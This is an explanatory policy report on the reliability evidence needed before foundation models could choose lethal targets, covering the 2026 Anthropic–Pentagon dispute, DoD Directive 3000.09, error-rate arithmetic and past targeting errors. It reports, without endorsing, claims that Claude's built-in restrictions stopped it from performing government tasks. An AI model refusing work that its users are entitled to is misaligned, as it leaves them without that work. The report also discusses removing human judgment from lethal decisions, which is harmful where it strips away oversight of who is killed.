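# What reliability evidence would justify delegating lethal decisions to AI models

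## Background: what would be delegated, and the rules now in force

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has switched it on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some are decades old, such as warship guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. A newer possibility is to hand the choice of target to a foundation model, a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on foundation models. Whether such delegation could be acceptable depends partly on ethics and law, and partly on how reliable the model would have to be and how anyone could show that it was that reliable.

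### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question became a public dispute in February 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the contract terms for the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

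In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most capable models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and the necessary guardrails did not exist (Amodei, 2026). He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. In emails to the Pentagon, he had based the same judgment on Claude's training, testing and known failure modes.

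The Pentagon rejected the limits, but its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass surveillance, which he said was illegal, and did not want to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". His post, quoted in NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*, asked to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". He said that a supplier's veto could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk, and that the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

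Both sides were worried about reliability, but Anthropic feared that the model would attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that the model, or the company behind it, would refuse to work when needed. Neither Amodei's statement nor Parnell's post gives an error rate that would be acceptable to his side.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The courts disagreed. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The judge noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black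 box" model. The judge also noted that the Pentagon was free to pick another supplier.

In September a federal appeals court ruled the other way under the second statute, by a vote of 2–1 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. These cases concerned retaliation, procedure and supply-chain law, and neither outcome establishes how often Claude would pick a wrong target.

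Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the petition argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case remained open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

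In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October it had stopped using Claude, which it had used to analyse intelligence data through a system called Maven (BBC News Mundo, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The litigation concerns one company, but Amodei's reliability claim was about frontier AI in general and applies just as much to the models that replaced Claude.

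### What a foundation model is

The automatic functions in older weapons follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. A ship's defence system might fire when an object on radar exceeds a certain speed, is approaching the ship and sends no friendly identification signal. Anyone with the code can read the rule, and testers can try values just above and just below each limit.

A classifier is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that developers adjust on labelled examples (such as pictures marked "tank" or "truck") until the network's outputs match the labels. Nobody can read a rule off the weights. But the classifier has a fixed task, which is to take a picture and give a score for each label on a short list, so testers can run it on new pictures and count its mistakes.

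A foundation model is a very large neural network that developers first train on a general task. For a language model, the task is to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Many current models also take images as input. Further training makes the model follow instructions, so the same model can summarise a report, describe a photograph or plan a route, depending on its written instructions, or prompt. If engineers connect the model to other software, it can also issue commands. The software carries out a command and returns the result to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. A model that works in this way is called an agent.

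In *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026), Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, compared language models with earlier AI models. Around 2019, he said, an AI model given drone imagery would report that it showed 20 people. A language model can add that none of them were there the day before, that they have weapons near them, and that they are standing beside a vehicle with a certain range. It can nearly write the first draft of the intelligence report and can recommend which aircraft or artillery within range should strike.

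That breadth makes the model harder to test. A classifier can only give a wrong label, but a foundation model can also invent a detail in a summary, misapply a rule it was given, or decline the task. Its output depends on the prompt and the rest of its input, so a test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, sensors and connected software, and may not hold when any of them changes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals or reflect mistaken judgments in the training data, and that these risks rise when a model acts with little or no supervision.

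### The steps of a targeting decision

Armed forces divide the process in different ways, but six steps recur. Suppose a drone is watching a road in an area where an enemy unit operates, and a truck appears.

1. **Detect.** The sensors pick up an object that may matter. A classifier can do this from the video alone. A foundation model could also search weeks of imagery, intercepted messages and patrol reports for signs that something is worth a look.
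2. **Identify.** Someone has to establish what the truck is and whose it is. A foundation model could combine the picture with text, for instance a report that the unit has been moving ammunition in civilian vehicles. The combination helps if the report is right and misleads if it is out of date.
3. **Judge lawfulness and collateral damage.** The law of war allows attacks only on military targets. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and it requires feasible precautions. Staff therefore estimate who else is near the road, what a given munition would do to them, and whether the rules of engagement permit the strike. A foundation model could draft all of this. Older software could calculate a blast radius but could not weigh harm against advantage.
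4. **Decide.** A commander or operator approves the attack, turns it down or waits. A model could supply a recommendation, or the system's designers could let its output count as the approval.
5. **Engage.** The weapon is released and guided to the target. A model working as an agent could issue the release command through connected software.
6. **Assess.** Analysts compare images from before and after to see whether the strike hit the truck, whether it harmed anyone else and whether to strike again. A model could write the assessment, but if the same model chose the target, the mistake that led it to the truck may reappear in its account of the result.

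The uses Allen described fall within the first four steps and stop short of the decision itself. The D.C. Circuit described the opposite extreme, a deployment in which Claude "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", determines that the criteria for attack are met and launches the strike. The technical difference between the two is small, because a system that already produces a recommendation in a fixed format needs little more than a software connection to act on it.

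Approval by a person is also a weaker safeguard than it looks when that person knows the target only through the model's summary. If the summary describes a farm truck as an ammunition carrier, the operator may approve the strike in good faith. Errors in the second and third steps can therefore kill people even while a person still performs the fourth, and delegating the fourth as well removes the last chance for someone to notice those errors.

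### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

American policy draws its main line at the selection of targets. The governing document is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sorts weapons as follows:

- An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
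- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose design lets an operator step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It does not need anyone's approval before it fires.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. "Any tank of this model" is a class of target and does not qualify.

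The semi-autonomous category allows a great deal of automation. Software may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition. A foundation model could do all of these tasks, and the weapon would remain semi-autonomous as long as the operator kept control of the choice of targets. The definition sets no minimum for how long the operator must look or how much they must know, although the directive elsewhere requires training and "appropriate care".

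The directive requires that a weapon's design let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when and how they use force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. The judgment can come early, since the officials who review a design look for it in the weapon's "envisioned planning and employment processes". On this reading, a commander who activates a weapon for two hours over a stretch of sea, knowing what it will fire at, has exercised judgment even if nobody sees the individual targets. Allen, whom Lee calls an architect of the current policy, likewise said that the United States has no policy against developing autonomous weapons and only subjects them to extra technical and procedural scrutiny.

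The scrutiny a weapon receives depends on its use. Autonomous weapons generally need testing and approval from senior officials, both before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from this senior review, including those that target equipment rather than people to defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden attack. The exemption would usually cover a weapon that shoots down drones over a cleared sea area, but would not cover one that chooses people to attack in a city. The directive sets no maximum failure rate for either use, and has the Pentagon's research and engineering office oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

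The 2023 directive replaced a 2012 version and appears to remain in force unrevised. In July 2026 Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing that the directive's definitions needed an update, and complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In the February dispute, for example, Amodei wrote about weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely", and Parnell disclaimed weapons "without human involvement". The directive's category is wider than either phrase because it includes weapons that a person watches and can stop. The Pentagon could therefore field a drone that selects its own targets under supervision and describe this as human involvement, even though the drone would be an autonomous weapon under the directive.

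### The direction of policy in 2026

The clause that Anthropic refused is now general policy. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an "AI-first" strategy memorandum that instructs officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under this clause, the law and the Pentagon's own rules limit how the military uses a model, instead of the supplier's terms. The Pentagon's rules are easier to change than a statute. The department can rewrite Directive 3000.09, which is an internal policy, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can already waive the senior review it requires in cases of urgent military need.

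The Pentagon is also reorganising around drones. On 30 September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single headquarters led by a four-star officer. The command is to have a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memorandum that Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if legislation does not come. The approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. This does not specify how much target selection machines will do, because a pilot on the ground can still select every target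 for an unmanned drone.

In early April President Trump told *Time* that people would always make lethal decisions and that he "wouldn't allow AI to do it". According to Lee, he called it a decision that "a president has to make". Presidents do not approve individual engagements, so it is unclear whether he meant decisions like the one about the truck on the road or only the gravest ones. His remark does not amend the directive, and some members of Congress want more than his word. At a Senate hearing on 30 April, Kirsten Gillibrand raised the strike on a girls' school at Minab in Iran and told Hegseth that she had yet to hear him rule out AI making final targeting decisions. A bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin announced in March would require a person to decide "when and how" the military launches autonomous weapons.

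## Setting the requirement: which errors count and how rare they must be

A commander can use a supplier's claim that a model is "99% reliable" only if the supplier states which error the figure refers to, what unit it applies to (each look, object, engagement or hour) and under what conditions it holds.

The choice of unit can greatly change the reported error rate. Suppose the drone watching the road examines each passing vehicle ten times, and its model mistakes a farm truck for a military one in 0.1% of those looks. If the mistakes are independent, the model will misidentify about 1% of farm trucks at least once. If 300 farm trucks pass in an hour, that is about three trucks an hour. All three figures describe the same performance, so a manufacturer could advertise whichever looks best. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because a model that misidentifies a truck once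 will probably do so again from the same angle. The rate per truck would be lower than 1%, but testers would have to measure it directly because they could not calculate it from the rate per look.

Conditions matter just as much. A model might do very well on a desert road at noon and badly in a wet street at night, and its average performance would be misleading for both. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 gives a rough list of the conditions that count, since it requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. For a foundation model, the prompt and the connected software belong on the list too. Engineers use the term "operational domain" for the declared set of places, conditions, targets and uses for which the evidence should hold.

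### Four kinds of error

The most obvious error is engaging a non-target. The directive uses a wider term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This definition is harder to apply to an autonomous weapon because nobody picks the individual targets. The commander only describes what to target, such as "trucks carrying ammunition for this unit". Testers can score the weapon only if that description is precise enough for two people to label the same truck the same way.

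A system can also miss a target. A missed truck delivers its ammunition, and a missed drone at sea may kill the ship's crew. To the operator, a foundation model's refusal to act is also a miss, and this was the failure that worried the Pentagon about Claude. A weapon that never fires would avoid every wrongful strike, but the directive rules this out. Under its definition of failure, reducing risk does not mean reaching the lowest possible level "by never engaging targets".

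Third, a system can identify the truck correctly and still misjudge the collateral damage. It may overlook people nearby or mispredict what the munition will do to them. Testers can check both on a range where they know how many dummies stand around the truck and can measure the blast. They have a harder time testing for people inside buildings, whom the sensors may not have detected. The system can also overestimate the harm and call off a lawful strike.

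Finally, a system can attack the right kind of target outside the authorised time or area. The truck may have crossed a border, or a ceasefire may have just begun. The directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to stop or ask an operator for input. This is the easiest of the four errors to prevent, because simple conventional software can check the time and coordinates and block the weapon's release whatever the model recommends. The check still depends on a correct position fix, which jamming can prevent.

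Breaches of this kind are worth counting even when nobody gets hurt, because near misses are more common than deaths and so give testers more data. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a proposed reporting programme for military AI that would cover events in which a system "operates outside approved guardrails", as well as those in which it causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm.

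A requirement has to limit several of these errors together. Most classifiers produce a score, and designers set the threshold above which the system acts. If they lower the threshold, the system misses fewer targets but strikes more non-targets. A supplier could therefore meet a limit on either error rate alone by letting the other rise. The two rates are informative only if they are measured at the same settings.

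An overall rate can also hide a very high error rate in a small category. Suppose a system sees 9,950 non-targets, of which 20 are ambulances, and it attacks every ambulance but no other non-targets. Its false engagement rate, the share of non-targets that it would engage, is 0.2%. No commander could lawfully use this weapon near a hospital, even though that rate looks tolerable beside many published accuracy figures. Medical vehicles, surrendering soldiers and children therefore each need a separate error limit.

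### What the law of war requires

Much of the relevant law appears in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war. Some of the treaty's rules translate into errors that testers can count, but others require judgments on which competent lawyers and commanders disagree.

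The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. Applying it is close to an ordinary classification task when the target is a particular model of tank in the open. People are harder to classify because their status can depend on what they are doing. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers gain protection when they clearly express an intention to surrender, or when wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, provided they stop fighting and do not try to escape. A soldier can therefore become protected within seconds while wearing the same uniform. Testers can stage an unmistakable surrender and count how often the system recognises it, but they cannot determine by experiment whether a villager who drives supplies to a front line is taking a direct part in hostilities, because lawyers have not settled how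 far that phrase extends.

When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to treat them as one. A similar presumption protects places that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. If a model attaches a probability to each identification, testers can check whether it is calibrated. For example, about 95% of the people it labels as fighters with 95% confidence should be fighters. But someone still has to decide whether 95% confidence is enough, because the protocol does not state how much doubt triggers the presumption and testing cannot determine it.

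Proportionality, the rule that requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, is only partly testable. Testers can measure how well a system counts bystanders or predicts a blast, but there is no agreed way to weigh bystanders' lives against the military value of destroying an ammunition truck. The rule also applies to what the attacker expected at the time, so casualty records alone cannot show how often a system judged correctly, because civilians may die in a lawful strike or escape a reckless one unharmed. A more promising test would give the same cases to the model and a panel of experienced commanders and military lawyers, then compare their answers. This would measure only agreement with the panel, and when the panel splits six to four, there is no right answer to score the model against.

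Testers can only partly measure compliance with the duty to take feasible precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Testers can record whether a drone with fuel to spare took a second look at the truck, or whether it aborted when a child walked into view. Deciding whether another pass was feasible with an enemy missile battery nearby again requires judgment.

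Where part of the requirement is hard to measure, designers can leave the judgment to a person or narrow the operational domain until the judgment becomes easy. A system that shoots down drones over a cleared sea area has no bystanders to consider and rarely meets an object of doubtful status, so the countable errors cover most of what could go wrong. A system that chooses people to attack in a city faces these judgments in nearly every engagement. It would need a low false engagement rate, but that rate would provide almost no evidence that its attacks were proportionate.

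### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in its guide to these reviews that the article does not specify how a state should determine this. Reviewers may approve a weapon, reject it, or approve it with restrictions, such as allowing its use at sea but not in towns.

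The reviewers are lawyers, but they need technical evidence. According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, they must be able to understand a weapon's training processes, test results, computer modelling, technical specification and likely effects. If a private company developed the weapon, they may have to consult the company. This is awkward for a government that buys a commercial foundation model, because the developer holds most of what a reviewer would want to know about the training data and known failures.

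Buchan also points to the opacity of neural networks. A reviewer can use a hand-written firing rule to reason about how a system would behave in situations that nobody tested. With a neural network, the reviewer has mainly the test results, and each result is good evidence only for situations that resemble the test.

The protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. To judge whether a foundation model meets this standard, a reviewer would need its false engagement rate for each set of conditions and each protected category, the accuracy of its collateral damage estimates, its record of staying within limits of time and area, and examples of what it does when the evidence is ambiguous. The protocol does not specify the error rate above which a weapon counts as impossible to direct, so the reviewer would have to set that threshold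 even with complete test results.

Few states may be drawing it in practice. More than 170 have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States reviews new weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects a customary rule binding on states outside the treaty. Under Directive 3000.09, lawyers must complete a preliminary review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and another before the military fields it.

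A foundation model makes this timetable harder to follow, because a unit in the field could change the model's behaviour by rewriting its prompt. Commanders and their legal advisers may carry out reviews themselves, but Buchan doubts they would have the technical knowledge, or access to the right experts, to assess complex AI. One answer would be to freeze the prompt along with the rest of the approved system.

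### Why rare targets need very low error rates

Even a low error rate can make most strikes wrongful if real targets are rare. Suppose a system surveys 50 real targets and 9,950 other objects. It nominates for attack 95% of the real targets (its recall) and 1% of the other objects (its false engagement rate). That is about 47 real targets and 100 other objects, so about 32% of its nominations are real targets (its precision). If nobody checks the nominations, roughly two strikes in three will hit something the commander did not want to hit.

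The general formula is:

precision = (recall × targets) ÷ (recall × targets + false engagement rate × non-targets)

Even if the system found all 50 targets, precision would rise only to 33%, because the wrongful nominations come from the much larger group of non-targets. To reach 99% precision with 95% recall, the system must nominate no more than about one non-target for every 99 real targets, which requires a false engagement rate of roughly 0.005%, or one in 20,000. The table shows the effect of different false engagement rates, with recall fixed at 95%.

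| Objects seen | Lawful targets | False engagement rate | Real targets nominated | Non-targets nominated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 1% | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 47.5 | 10 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.01% | 47.5 | 1 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.005% | 47.5 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 1% | 85.5 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

The last row could describe a ship under drone attack in a cleared area, where nearly everything in the air is hostile. A system with a false engagement rate of 1% does better there than a system with a rate 200 times lower does among the 10,000 objects. Much of the difference between narrow and broad delegation comes from this arithmetic, apart from any added difficulty the model has in interpreting cities.

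A test can conceal the problem if it uses equal numbers of targets and non-targets, which is a natural way to get the most from a limited number of runs. With 50 of each, the first system in the table would nominate 47.5 targets and 0.5 non-targets on average, so its precision in the test would be 99%. With the same error rates, its precision in the field would be 32%.

Precision can also fall during an operation even if the model does not change. If most of the enemy unit withdraws and only five targets remain among the 10,000 objects, the system with the 0.005% rate drops from 99% precision to about 90%. It therefore makes sense to write the requirement as a limit on the false engagement rate and to recalculate the expected precision for each deployment. The calculation also assumes that all non-targets are equally easy to reject. A neighbourhood full of vehicles that look like the enemy's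 would raise the false engagement rate.

### How the Pentagon's safety standard grades risk

American weapons programmes already have a method for deciding how much a given failure matters, set out in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012). Engineers list the ways a system could cause a mishap, assign each a severity and a probability, and look up the combination in a matrix that gives a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

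Severity has four categories, from Negligible to Catastrophic, and any mishap that could cause a death is Catastrophic. An appendix suggests numbers for the probability levels, but these are only guidance, and programmes must document the numerical definitions they use. The matrix works as follows for a mishap that could kill someone.

| Probability level | Suggested range | Risk level if someone could die |
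|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium |

A risk of death therefore never falls to Low. It disappears from the matrix only if designers eliminate the hazard, and the standard does not allow them to claim elimination based on training, warnings or doctrine.

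The risk level in the matrix also depends on the unit of exposure. In the appendix, a probability is the number of mishaps divided by an amount of exposure, which can be measured in missile firings, flight hours, miles driven, years of service or other units. For the system with a false engagement rate of 0.005%, the probability of a wrongful strike per non-target seen is one in 20,000, which is Remote, and the risk is Serious. Per engagement it is about one in 100, which is Probable, and the risk is High. Per batch of 10,000 objects it is close to one in two, which is Frequent. A programme office could therefore lower the risk level of the same weapon by changing the denominator. For unintended engagements, a rate per engagement and a rate per deployment would both be harder to make look favourable than a rate per object.

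The severity scale is also too coarse for this purpose. A strike on one driver and a strike on a bus with forty passengers are both Catastrophic, and the matrix treats them alike unless the programme obtains approval for a modified version.

The Department of Defense also wrote the 2012 text mainly with accidents in mind, such as a munition that explodes in storage. It defines a mishap in terms of unintentional death or damage, which is an awkward fit when a weapon works as designed but hits the wrong truck, because the attack was intentional. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a 2023 amendment that defined civilian harm and listed its mitigation among the requirements a programme may have to meet. The plan behind the amendment called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. None of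 the changes Hales lists sets a maximum rate of civilian harm. The standard is still in use, and the Department of the Air Force refers to it in *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its safety rules from May.

The Department of Defense treats software separately because it considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and does not accept historical data as a basis for it. Programmes instead combine severity with how much control the software has over the hardware. The highest control category is for software that acts with no predetermined way for a person or device to detect a fault and intervene safely. If such software could kill, the programme must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. A programme that does not complete this work must record the software's contribution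 to risk as High.

The standard does not require the code analysis if a person or separate device has to complete the command and the system has redundant, independent safeguards against each hazard. An operator who knows about a target only through the model's summary is hardly an independent safeguard, so a system that only recommends strikes might also need the full analysis. That analysis would reveal less about a foundation model than about conventional software, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights rather than its code.

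### "Acceptable levels" without a number

The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", and it sets no limit on that risk. An official can accept even a High risk, although a representative of the weapon's users must formally agree.

Directive 3000.09 leaves the same gap. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" and meet a standard that reflects the potential consequences of a mistake. The directive gives no figure and leaves the minimum thresholds to the Pentagon's research and engineering office.

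There is a case for leaving a numerical requirement out of a general policy, because a single figure for every weapon would be too strict for a ship under attack or too lax for a city. But the Department of Defense could still set a figure for each use, most simply by starting with the number of wrongful strikes it would tolerate. Suppose it would accept an average of one a year. If a system encounters 9,950 non-targets every day, its false engagement rate must be no higher than about one in 3.6 million. A system over a cleared sea area that encounters ten non-targets a day could meet the same limit with a rate of one in 3,650, which is about a thousand times higher. The system with 99% precision in the table, used every day, would carry out about 180 wrongful strikes a year.

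How many errors to tolerate is a political and moral choice, and it should depend on what the weapon achieves and what would happen without it. Borrowing a figure from another field does not avoid that choice. Civil aviation, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but an hourly target does not account for how many civilians a weapon encounters, which could be none or thousands in an hour.

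The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from U.S. Senators Coons and Reed, would write much of the directive's review process into law. It would sort autonomous weapons into those that pose "little to no risk" to human life if they fail and those that pose a moderate to high risk. Approvals would expire after three years. The bill's review and testing provisions repeat the directive's "sufficient standard" without setting an error rate.

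The bill does contain a relative test. It would make an exception to the review requirements for a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the Secretary of Defense reviewed the weapon and found it "safer and more reliable for the intended use" than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision. The Secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any of them could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. A separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply. The exception does not specify which errors the Secretary should compare, or the unit over which to count them. If the new weapon missed fewer targets than the supervised one but struck more civilians, the Secretary would have to decide whether it was more reliable.

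## Comparison with human decision-makers

The exception in the Coons and Reed bill reflects the common view that officials don't need to set an absolute limit on a machine's errors if testers can show that it makes fewer than the people it would replace. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument for this view in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010).

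Arkin expected robots to follow the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire in uncertain situations. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine data from many sensors quickly. As evidence of how soldiers behave, he cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or their property and fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. He had in mind robots working beside soldiers on narrow missions, and he later supported a moratorium until the technology was good enough.

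The argument needs four premises:

1. People attack wrong targets at a known rate.
2. The system does the same task and attacks wrong targets less often.
3. The total number of wrongful attacks is what matters, whoever suffers them.
4. The system's remaining errors are at least as easy to find and correct as people's errors.

If all four are true, keeping people in charge costs innocent lives.

### Three investigations of human error

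On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later replayed data from the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracked aircraft automatically. The data showed an airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported a fighter descending towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had probably distorted the data unconsciously to fit the attack they expected.

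Arkin cites the USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in favour of machines, and a system that acted on the recorded altitude might well not have fired. But the airliner had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian military shared, was flying towards the ship and had not answered the ship's radio warnings, so a system that fired on the basis of those facts would have shot it down too.

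On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. According to US Central Command's investigation, the crew was looking for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had taken off early without the list of protected sites, and its data link had failed. When the coordinates led the crew to an empty field, they chose a nearby building that resembled the description they had heard over the radio. Headquarters had the list and the coordinates of the building the crew was about to attack, but nobody there noticed that those coordinates were on the list.

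Before the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021, drone operators spent about eight hours following a white Toyota whose driver they mistook for an Islamic State bomber. The driver was an aid worker, and the missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, attributed the strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. His team could see a child in the video about two minutes before the launch, although he said the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended assigning someone to argue against the prevailing interpretation during such operations.

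### The Minab school strike

The strike on the school at Minab that Senator Gillibrand raised with Hegseth took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children, though published counts differ. A preliminary US military inquiry determined that American forces had carried out the attack, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the US government rejected the mission's report and had not directly accepted responsibility.

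Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous sources. They told Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the military had relied on outdated intelligence describing the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Senior commanders allegedly bypassed warnings that the information was old, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed and the relevant systems did not exchange data. These accounts are compatible with the UN mission's conclusion about the point of impact, since a missile can hit exactly the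 building that planners chose even if they are wrong about what is inside.

The Pentagon's findings could confirm or correct this account. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, but the command kept it, and a US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

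The role of AI is less clear still. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons for the campaign. Claude was part of Maven at the time, and The Decoder repeats earlier reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Those reports do not show that the school was one of them. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that investigators looked into whether AI was to blame and that officials considered human error more likely. Former officers and others told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound had probably been on a list of targets that people had compiled over decades.

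Those accounts date from March, before the investigating officer submitted the report. No public evidence shows that AI selected the school, but none rules out that Maven moved the site up the list or helped planners approve it faster.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search would have revealed the school. That is plausible for a model instructed to check each target against current sources, but a model that only ranked entries in the existing database would have repeated the error.

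### Unknown error rates and unequal tasks

The four cases show how people make mistakes but not how often. To calculate a rate, an investigator would also need the number of buildings and vehicles that crews examined and rightly left alone, and armed forces do not publish that number.

Even the count of wrongful strikes is unreliable. The Pentagon defended the Kabul strike for more than two weeks, until journalists showed who the driver was. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of those deaths may have been lawful collateral damage, so the one-in-five figure is not an error rate.

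Direct comparisons of people and machines are scarce. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The data are old by AI standards, and the percentage of correct identifications does not measure how many non-targets Maven or the analysts would have attacked.

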